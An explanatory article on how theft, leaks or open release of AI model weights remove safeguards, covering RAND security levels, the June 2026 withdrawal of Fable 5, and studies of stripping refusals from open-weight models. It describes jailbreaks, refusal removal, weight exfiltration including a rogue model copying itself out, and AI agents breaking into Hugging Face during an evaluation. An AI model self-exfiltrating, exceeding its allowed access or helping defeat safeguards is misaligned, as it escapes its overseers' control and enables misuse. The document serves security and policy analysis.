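# Theft and open release of AI model weights as an irreversible loss of safeguards

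## How control of the weights supports a model's safeguards

The AI model behind a chatbot is a large file of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers gradually adjust these numbers until the model's output is useful, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. A computer can then use the weights to calculate a reply to whatever a user types. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the ways of sharing a model on a scale from no outside access to free publication of the weights, code and training data.

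Most people use models through hosted access. They type into an app, or their software sends a request over a programming interface, and the provider's servers run the model and send back only the answer. The weights stay on machines belonging to the provider or its cloud partners. Some services let customers fine-tune a model, or train it a little further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. People often call these models open source, which is a bit loose, since most developers don't release the training code and data.

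Someone who downloads a model can run it on their own device without sending sensitive data to a third party, and a small team can adapt it to a minority language that no large company serves. These freedoms and the safety problem both arise because the developer no longer controls access to the model.

### Where the safeguards run

Built-in safeguards are part of the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, or keep hazardous material out of its training data so that the model never learns it. Provider-side safeguards run outside the model, on the provider's own systems, while people use it. The table lists the main safeguards on a hosted model and what each one relies on.

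| Safeguard | Where it runs | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The provider's account system | Users who can reach the model only through an account, and a reliable way to tell who they are |
| Input and output filters | The provider's servers, next to the model | Sight of every request and reply, and extra computing power |
| Usage monitoring | The provider's logs and review teams | Stored records, and software or staff to go through them |
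| Rate limits | The provider's servers, where requests arrive | A count of requests per user, and some obstacle to opening many accounts |
| Account suspension | The provider's account system | Monitoring that finds the abuse, and identity checks that keep the person from signing up again |
| Repairs | The provider's servers | News of the fault, and central control of the version everyone uses |
| Withdrawal | The servers of the provider and its partners | No working copy in anyone else's hands |
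| Refusal training | The weights | Weights that the user cannot alter |

Developers use identity checks to decide who may use a model and which version they get. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes tiered schemes in which, for example, a verified medical researcher gets a model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, offers its strongest systems this way. In June 2026 it released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The company kept this arrangement in September, making Fable 5.1 generally available and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases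 new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If the two products share one model, much of what separates the public version from the restricted one is outside the weights, and a thief who copied the weights would presumably get the abilities of both.

Filters are usually classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies for harmful content. Some can stop an answer while the model is still producing it. One kind, the linear probe, needs less computing power. It checks the model's activations (the intermediate results of its calculation) for patterns associated with harmful or deceptive output, though developers generally have to retrain it for each new model version. Requests flagged by Fable 5's filter go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were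 probably harmless so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones.

A user can split a malicious task into innocent-looking steps, or spread it over several accounts, and a classifier that checks one step at a time may miss it. Stored logs let the provider review weeks of use and find patterns that don't show in any single request. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 for this reason and admitted that the policy hurt it somewhat with customers. Human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases, though this is slow and reduces users' privacy somewhat. If they conclude that someone is abusing the model, the provider can end the session or close the account.

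Rate limits support the other safeguards by capping how many requests a user can make in a given time, which matters most against automation. Finding a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets around the safeguards, may take a great many attempts, and a cap makes the search slower and easier to notice.

Refusal training is the only safeguard that is part of the weights themselves. The developer trains the model on examples of declining dangerous requests and rewards the answers that human or AI raters prefer. The model mostly retains its dangerous knowledge, and someone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Even this safeguard therefore depends on the provider. Customers who fine-tune a hosted model have to submit their training examples to the provider, which can screen them for attempts to remove the refusals, but nobody screens the fine-tuning that people do on their own computers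 with a copy of the weights.

The layers therefore support one another, and developers rely on this. Anthropic calls its approach defence in depth, in which no single layer is perfect but an attacker has to defeat several of them. However, seven of the eight safeguards in the table work only if the provider controls the machines on which the model runs.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

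Withdrawal is the bluntest of these controls, and Anthropic used it in June 2026. The company had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the US government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the order's arrival time as 5:21 p.m. Eastern. The company switched both models off for all customers and left its other models running.

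The order concerned only foreigners, but Anthropic applied the restriction to everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Because its identity checks were too coarse, it fell back on a control that requires no information about the user.

Anthropic shut down access to the models in one evening. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the notice on Anthropic's status page, is timed 12:50 a.m. on 13 June, which IsDown (2026) lists elsewhere as Universal Time. That is 8:50 p.m. Eastern on 12 June, about three and a half hours after the order. Anthropic's control also extended to machines it did not own. Amazon's cloud business served the models to its own customers, and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026)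 reproduces its notice, dated 36 minutes later, that Amazon was revoking access for all users in all regions at Anthropic's request.

The models stayed off for just under three weeks. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The order had followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. In the meantime, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block this technique. By the company's account, it works in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. When the model came back, the classifier applied to every user, including any who would have preferred the old filter, and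 nobody had to install anything. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot guarantee that users will adopt it.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It considered the jailbreak narrow and argued that if such jailbreaks were generally grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, new releases would halt across the industry. The two sides also disagree about how the order came about. A source familiar with the company said that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull the model, without earlier notice of a national security threat (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem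 or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

The episode still shows how control of the weights lets a company withdraw a model. The company cut off a model in worldwide use within hours of receiving one letter from a government. If the weights had been on public download sites since Tuesday, every downloaded copy would have kept running despite the letter. Even so, withdrawing the model could not take back the answers users had received in the first three days.

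The power to withdraw a model also leaves its users dependent on whoever holds that power, as European politicians quickly pointed out. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. To these critics, a model that nobody can switch off from abroad looks safer to depend on. This is one of the better arguments for open release, but the inability to switch a model off also makes an open release hard to correct.

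### The argument in four premises

Many people in AI safety treat the loss of the weights as a class of accident of its own, worse than other failures that look just as bad on the day. The reasoning behind this has four premises:

1. Most of a model's safeguards depend on control of the weights.
2. A developer that has lost this control cannot regain it.
3. The harm then continues without correction.
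4. The people who gain the weights could not have got the same capability otherwise.

A risk framework, the rules a developer or regulator uses to rank dangers and choose precautions, should therefore treat the theft or open release of model weights as more serious than a correctable failure that is equally likely and initially does as much harm.

For a fair comparison, suppose that a jailbreak of a hosted model and a theft of the weights each have probability *p* and each do damage *H* before anyone reacts. Misuse then adds harm at a rate of *r* per month, counting only harm that would not have happened anyway. If the provider needs *T* months to fix the jailbreak, the jailbreak's expected harm is *p* × (*H* + *rT*). If the stolen weights stay useful to a misuser for *L* months, the theft's expected harm is *p* × (*H* + *rL*), which is greater by *p* × *r* × (*L* − *T*). A framework that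 scores both events only by likelihood and initial damage leaves out this difference.

Each premise supports a part of that expression, and each could fail. The first is a reason to expect a sizeable *r*, because filters, monitoring and suspensions no longer limit misuse. Counting the safeguards in a table does not prove this, however, because the few that stay in the file might prevent most misuse if developers could make built-in safeguards very hard to remove. The second premise makes *L* long and puts it beyond the developer's control. Bengio and colleagues support this premise for published weights. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but no one can withdraw every existing copy.

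The third premise is weaker than it looks, because correction can happen outside the model. Software companies can patch the flaws that a model finds, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such measures could lower *r* while the weights are still in circulation.

The fourth premise has the largest effect on the size of the result. If a misuser could get equivalent help elsewhere, *r* is close to zero and the difference disappears, however permanent the loss. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June. It ran the task from the Amazon report on other models and found that every one it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and another developer's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no unique capability. Yet in the same post, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding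 and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Both statements can be true because the jailbreak reached only a small, ordinary part of what the model could do, while a copy of the weights would have provided all of it, including abilities that no other model matched that June.

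## Theft, leak and publication as distinct events

Model weights can get out when someone steals them, when someone who holds a copy passes it on, or when the developer publishes them on purpose. The comparison of a jailbreak with a theft gave each event a probability *p*. This makes sense for a theft, because nobody at the developer chooses it, but a single probability can't describe all three ways that weights get out.

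Weight theft is copying the weights without being entitled to a copy. The thief may be an employee or an outsider who breaks into the developer's systems. Staff who work on a model generally use it on the company's servers and have no right to take the file away, so an engineer who takes it commits theft, whatever the motive. In a leak, someone entitled to a copy makes it available to people who are not, either by accident, such as by storing the file where the public can reach it, or deliberately, such as when a research partner passes it to outsiders against the terms. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

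Security specialists often speak of exfiltration instead. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) uses the word to mean an unauthorised copy of the weights, which takes the model out of the developer's control entirely. That covers theft and most deliberate leaks. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, includes among the dangers a rogue model that copies itself out, which would count as theft by an insider under the definition above. Distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's answers, copies no weights and so falls outside all three definitions.

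| | Theft | Leak | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends up with the weights | At first one group, which may keep, sell or publish them | Anyone, if the copy reaches a public site | Anyone |
| Whether the developer knows | Perhaps not, or only much later | Usually, once the copy is public | Yes, in advance |
| Whether warning is possible | Only if the developer catches the thief in the act | Rarely | Yes, for as long as the developer likes |
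| Hazard or decision | A hazard, which depends on attackers and defences | A hazard, though the developer decides how many people hold copies | A decision |

A thief usually has reason to keep quiet. An intelligence service that has copied a leading model gains most while its rivals lack the model and the developer does not know about the theft. Theft may therefore give the weights to very few actors, though capable ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) adds that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies to deploy models safely.

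Whether such a theft is worse than publication depends on what the model can do. If the main danger is that it could guide an amateur through making a weapon, publication is worse because it puts the model in more hands. If the main danger is that it could find flaws in another country's power grid, one well-staffed agency could probably do more with it than a million casual downloaders. A thief can also publish the weights later, or lose them to another thief, so a theft may still end with everyone having them.

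An open release also allows more time to prepare than a theft does. Before the release, the developer can test the exact file it plans to publish and give software companies time to fix the flaws that the model finds. A thief takes the model as it is on the day of the theft, possibly months before release and before the developer has finished its refusal training. A model in internal use is likely no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. But outsiders would be less prepared for its theft, since they may not know the model exists.

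A developer can rule out an open release by deciding against it, though it then gives up the benefits, but it cannot rule out theft however much it spends on security. As the US research organisation RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights*, securing particular copies has no value once a model is public, so a developer that publishes can stop guarding the file. A framework therefore needs an estimate of how likely theft is and a rule for when to release. Leaks call for both, because the developer chooses how many outsiders get a copy, and each of them adds to the chance that one will pass it on.

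### Mythos, Fireworks and LLaMA

News reports use the word "leak" loosely, as they did when a private Discord group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had described the model as too dangerous to release and in April 2026 limited it to about 40 companies, so that they could strengthen their security first. Members of the group gained access on the day of the announcement, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that the group had used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

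This account describes unauthorised use of a model. The group sent requests to the model on other people's machines, and Anthropic or its vendor could end this by cutting off the group's access. Despite the headline, nothing in the account suggests that anyone copied the weights.

The episode still reflects badly on controlled access, because the group kept using the model at least until the press found out. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people across the chosen companies could probably reach the model. He also speculated that China must have gained access.

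Fireworks AI is a harder case. The company helps more than 10,000 business customers run and train models. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. At first it detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report. On 24 October intruders reached Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud company that hosted them. Fireworks then updated its notice on 9 November. The new version, quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), admitted an effect on "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. (Secrets here are passwords and digital keys.)

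The severity of the incident is unclear. Access to a file does not necessarily mean that it was copied. An "incomplete" model could be one whose training had not finished, which would still run, or a fragment of a file, which might be useless. Chinese-language press reports translated the word differently. 林 used 不完整, "not whole", while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, used 未完成, "unfinished".

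If the intruders did take usable copies, this was a weight theft, and the victims were customers whose own systems had not been breached and who learned of it late. The software company Notion heard about the incident on 2 November and disconnected from Fireworks. Fireworks did not tell it until 6 November that the intruders might have reached customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Any theft probably gave the intruders little dangerous capability. Notion used Fireworks partly to run open-weight models, and if other customers were training adaptations of such models, a thief gained little beyond what anyone could download.

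The intruders seem to have wanted something else. Fireworks linked the breaches to LLMjacking, in which criminals hijack a company's access to hosted models and resell it. Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges exceed $100,000 in a single day and, at some organisations, reach a total of $1 million before the victims revoked access.

LLaMA, the language model that Meta announced in February 2023, is the best-known case of a leak. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy on a public forum. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. It adds a second, more arguable case from January 2024, when the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak and blamed an employee of an early customer.

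As far as anyone knows, both were leaks in the sense used here, because the copies came from people who had received them legitimately. Meta had already gone much of the way towards releasing the model by sending the file to many people it could not supervise. The leak took away its control over who could use the model, but the outcome was otherwise much like an open release. That July, Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

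### RAND's five security levels

The likelihood of theft depends on who attempts it and how well the developer guards the weights. RAND rates both on five-level scales. Operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, describes the people, time and money behind an attack. Security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system's ability to hold off attackers at the corresponding OC level. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, keeps these definitions.

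| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with some training, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
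| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations (OC4) | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities (OC5) | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders in the same class of attacker as criminal gangs, even though a disgruntled researcher has far less money, because it judged that robust defence against either takes a similar investment. An SL4 system "can likely" stop most attacks of the class it is designed to resist, but for SL5, the highest security level, RAND says only that a developer could plausibly claim this.

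SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates and a second login step. At SL2 the weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and the developer logs every sensitive action. At SL3 the developer plans for the possibility that an employee is hostile. Fewer people have access, and they work through software that makes copying the weights difficult. From SL4 on, the developer no longer relies on software alone. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing protects the weights even while the model is running by shielding data inside the chip. At SL5 all weights except the copies that serve users are on a completely isolated network. The number of independent layers of protection rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

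A limit on outgoing data can work because the weights are so large. For example, copying a two-terabyte file out of the secure area at one megabyte a second would take about 23 days of continuous transfer, which gives a developer that watches the link time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and not burdensome, while others expected them to fail and to interfere with legitimate use.

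RAND built the scheme from interviews with 32 experts and a catalogue of 38 kinds of attack, most of which attackers have already used. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top levels ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop anyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The table's rows for SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed guesses, and a company that meets the SL4 requirements has not proved that it can keep out an intelligence agency.

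In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. It thought the missing measures might take around five years to develop and put in place, until about 2029, and would probably need help from national security agencies. The measures would also make a company's daily work much harder. It would have to severely restrict access to the weights and rethink how it builds data centres. If an isolated system broke down, engineers could not plug in an outside device to find the fault, even with paying customers waiting. RAND was unsure whether companies would do this without outside pressure.

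Progress since then looks slow. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers had nearly finished SL2 and were moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that companies don't state this publicly. The SL5 Task Force is building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt.

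More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the field's most important needs for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and tamper-resistant hardware for holding weights came eighth. RAND had recommended work on both two years earlier, and had listed confidential computing among urgent measures, most of which it thought feasible within about a year. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a firm that sells security testing, which is more a reason to be careful with their advice on testing than with these two items.

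Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to the know-how behind AI training. A stolen training method is useful only to a thief with the computing power and staff to apply it, whereas someone with a weight file can run the model at once. But weights are easier to guard because a developer can keep them on a few servers, while people can reveal a training method in casual conversation.

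### What a clean record is worth

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND had already described the LLaMA leak, so the two statements are consistent only if leaks are not counted as thefts. The Fireworks case is the closest candidate to become public since then, but the published facts do not establish whether it was a theft of weights.

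This record is weak evidence that theft is rare. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner has nothing missing to notice. According to RAND, state-backed hackers usually stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that does discover a theft may prefer to stay silent. Fireworks, which had hired outside investigators, took a month to report that intruders had reached models.

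A rough calculation shows how much undisclosed thefts weaken the evidence from a clean public record. Suppose five leading developers each face the same yearly chance of theft, either 2% or 10%, for three years. If every theft became public, the probability of no publicly known thefts over those 15 developer-years would be 74% at the lower rate and 21% at the higher one. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely could then be 78% confident in the lower one after seeing a clean record. If only one theft in five became public, the probabilities would be 94% and 74%, and the same person could be only 56% confident.

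The lack of any known attack with a stolen model is slightly better evidence that no model has been stolen, since a thief who used one widely would risk revealing the theft, but a careful intelligence service would avoid using it widely.

### AI attackers and older estimates

RAND rated how feasible each attack was in 2024 and warned that some ratings might change substantially. One change since then is that attackers no longer need to be human. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that the two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had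 never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

A cost of $168 is well below the $1,000 budget that RAND gives an amateur attacker. RAND's five classes of attacker rest on the assumption that skill is expensive, so only a gang or a state can buy much of it. If a model supplies the skill, far more people can make a serious attempt, and an estimate that counts only well-funded attackers will be too low.

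The test network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that anyone with $168 can now steal from an AI company. The institute also tested the models with their safeguards off, while an ordinary customer would run into OpenAI's filters. Someone who had the weights could avoid those filters, so one theft could make the next one easier.

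AI agents have also carried out an attack outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents took part. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also used AI in its defence, analysing the attack with the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own machines so that none of the attackers' data left its systems.

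If a developer's defences have not changed since 2024, an estimate of its theft risk from that year is almost certainly too low now. Nobody can say by how much, because results from a simulated network are weak evidence about a company with a security team watching.

### How a yearly risk adds up

Even a small yearly risk becomes considerable over time. If the chance of theft in a year is *h*, the chance of getting through that year safely is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one theft is therefore

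1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ

If the annual probability *h* is 2%, the cumulative probability is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, over five years and about 18% over ten. If *h* is 10%, the cumulative probability over five years is 41%. Nobody has measured *h*, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

The formula assumes that *h* stays the same and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. If *h* changes, the yearly chances of avoiding theft are multiplied together. Two years at 2% followed by three at 4%, perhaps because AI attackers improve faster than the defences, give a 15% chance of theft over the five years. The risk also grows with the number of companies. If four developers hold comparable models and each faces 2% a year, the chance that at least one of them loses its weights within five years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Since the four probably share some software, a single flaw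 could expose them all, which makes the 33% somewhat too high but several thefts at once more likely.

A model is most worth stealing while it can do things that others can't, which may last a year or less, so at 2% a year the risk of losing it is about 2%. The developer then replaces it with a stronger model that also needs guarding. The 9.6% is the chance of losing at least one model in the series, which is the right figure for judging a company's security policy but too high for a decision about one model.

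The same arithmetic applies to open release. A developer that keeps its weights closed may still lose them, so a release should be compared with a closed model that has some chance of being stolen. A 2% annual chance of theft hardly changes the result. A 10% chance starts to count in favour of release, although most of the world still lacks the weights if the thief keeps them private.

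## Which safeguards are lost and what remains

No matter how a copy of the weights gets out, it runs without the provider's filters, logs, rate limits and account checks. Almost all provider-side safeguards are therefore lost. A developer can still publish a content filter along with a model, and a company that builds a product on the model may well keep the filter on. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such filters as useful against accidents and unskilled misusers, but adds that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch them off.

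Built-in safeguards come with the file, but someone who can change the weights can often remove refusals within minutes or hours. Gaps in a model's knowledge last much longer, though the encouraging results all come from small models.

### Removing refusals

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. A much shorter stage afterwards teaches it how to behave, including what to refuse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes the result as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. Someone can therefore remove the refusals without knowing any biology or chemistry. They only need to change the refusal behavior, either by training the model a little more or by editing the weights directly without training, which is called abliteration.

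*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of removing a model's refusals. The researchers tested two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, before and after stripping their refusals. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). One test measured how often a model complied with dangerous requests, and the other was a multiple-choice exam on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Multiplying the two results gives a rough score for the dangerous capability that a user can reach. The safety gap is the difference between the stripped model's score and the original's.

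On biology, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, while stripped ones complied with up to 95%. Stripping hardly changed their knowledge. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got about 55% of the exam questions right, and the largest got about 85%. If both complied 95% of the time after stripping, their scores (accuracy multiplied by compliance) would be 0.52 and 0.81. The originals' scores stayed below 0.05 at nearly every size, so a developer that tests only the version with refusals would see almost no increase in danger as its models grow.

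The score is crude because its two halves come from different questions, so a model could comply with a dangerous request and get the answer wrong. The exam is also easier than it looks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the exam's biology questions right. The smallest Llama's 55% is not much better, so the score probably overstates the gap for small models and understates how steeply it grows with size.

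Stripping safeguards can also damage a model. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals by extra training, the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Editing the weights caused no noticeable loss.

Several groups have tried to train models whose refusals are harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested such defences by running nine kinds of attack, with 40 settings tried for each, on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models had a special defence. The test excluded attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge exam by more than a tenth. An automated grader rated the harmfulness of answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, and every model scored above 0.74 under the worst attack. The most effective defence lowered the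 worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it had cut the model's accuracy on the general exam from about 45% to 18%, leaving the model much less useful. Larger models were also vulnerable in early runs, where those with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.93.

Some defences looked better against a deliberately weakened attack. One of them cut the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. But the attacker alone controls how much training to do, and has no reason to stop early. This is the central criticism of earlier tests in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which covers six defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found the same problem. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), but the best of these defences last only several hundred steps when outsiders attack them.

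### The newspaper test and the terrorism pilot

In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and the AI safety group Alice showed that removing a model's refusals now takes little skill. According to an alert by the law firm Akerman, a journalist used a free tool to strip the refusals from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on a standard laptop. The modified model then answered requests about biological agents and malware that the original had refused. A modified version of Google's Gemma 3 also answered requests about chemical agents. The tool's creator told the newspaper that he had removed the refusals from the newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

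The journalist may have run a compressed copy of Llama 3.3 on the laptop, since the model's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, more than nearly any laptop can hold in memory. Llama 3.3 was an easy target, because Dombrowski and colleagues had found the unmodified model much more compliant than the rest of its family. Akerman does not mention any expert checking the answers. The test is good evidence that refusals can be removed quickly, but weak evidence of what someone could do with the resulting model.

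A pilot study by Tech Against Terrorism gives a better idea of how well the refusals worked before they were removed. The organisation's director, Adam Hadley, reported the results in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel in July 2026. The team put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. It asked each question once and did not argue with refusals. Two of the models were versions with their safeguards stripped out, which third parties had posted on public sites. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

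However, the 27 models as a group refused outright only 57% of the time, and about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would find. Compliance rose from 17% when a request stated an intent to do harm to 42% when it was presented as research. For many of these models, stripping removes a safeguard that already fails fairly often, so more is lost when a model that refuses well is stripped. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest in the pilot, and anyone can download Falcon3 and try to strip its safeguards.

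The pilot tested only two stripped models and covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Hadley also uses the results to argue for more of the testing that Tech Against Terrorism does. Still, the results point in the same direction as all the laboratory findings.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If refusals can be removed this easily, a developer that plans to publish a model should first remove them and test what the model can do. Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done so. OpenAI published a test of this kind for gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Hadley overlooked this when he wrote in 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release with such a published test.

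In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own training methods to simulate an attack on the larger gpt-oss model. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it kept its other abilities. Then they tried to make it as dangerous as possible. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material on laboratory work. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

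They compared the result with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The worst-case gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1. It still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

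The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were unrelated to hacking skill, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon. In the simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the worst-case version had not reached High in either area. This conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

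OpenAI chose the attack, the tests and the threshold, and it had an interest in the outcome. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and their tools simple, so a later attacker might get more out of the model. But the budget was generous, and the test addresses the right question, which most release decisions had ignored. The reassuring result applies only to that model. Losing the refusals mattered little because the model's dangerous abilities were limited in 2025. The OpenAI models that broke into a hardened test network in every completed run this year would be unlikely to pass for the same reason.

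### Knowledge the model never had

Restoring a model's missing knowledge takes more training material than removing its refusals. Refusal is one tendency that shows up across thousands of topics, so a few dozen examples can reverse it nearly everywhere. But a model that learns how one virus behaves still has to learn about the next one, and someone has to find or write the material for both.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether this makes a safeguard last longer. They trained several models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first filtered out documents about potentially dangerous biology. The stricter filter looked only for suspicious terms and discarded a little over 8% of the pretraining documents. A more careful version passed suspicious documents to a classifier, and this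 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general exams and much worse on the biology questions.

The team then trained the filtered models on the kind of material the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted relearning it throughout, which made them more than ten times as durable as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the added safeguards.

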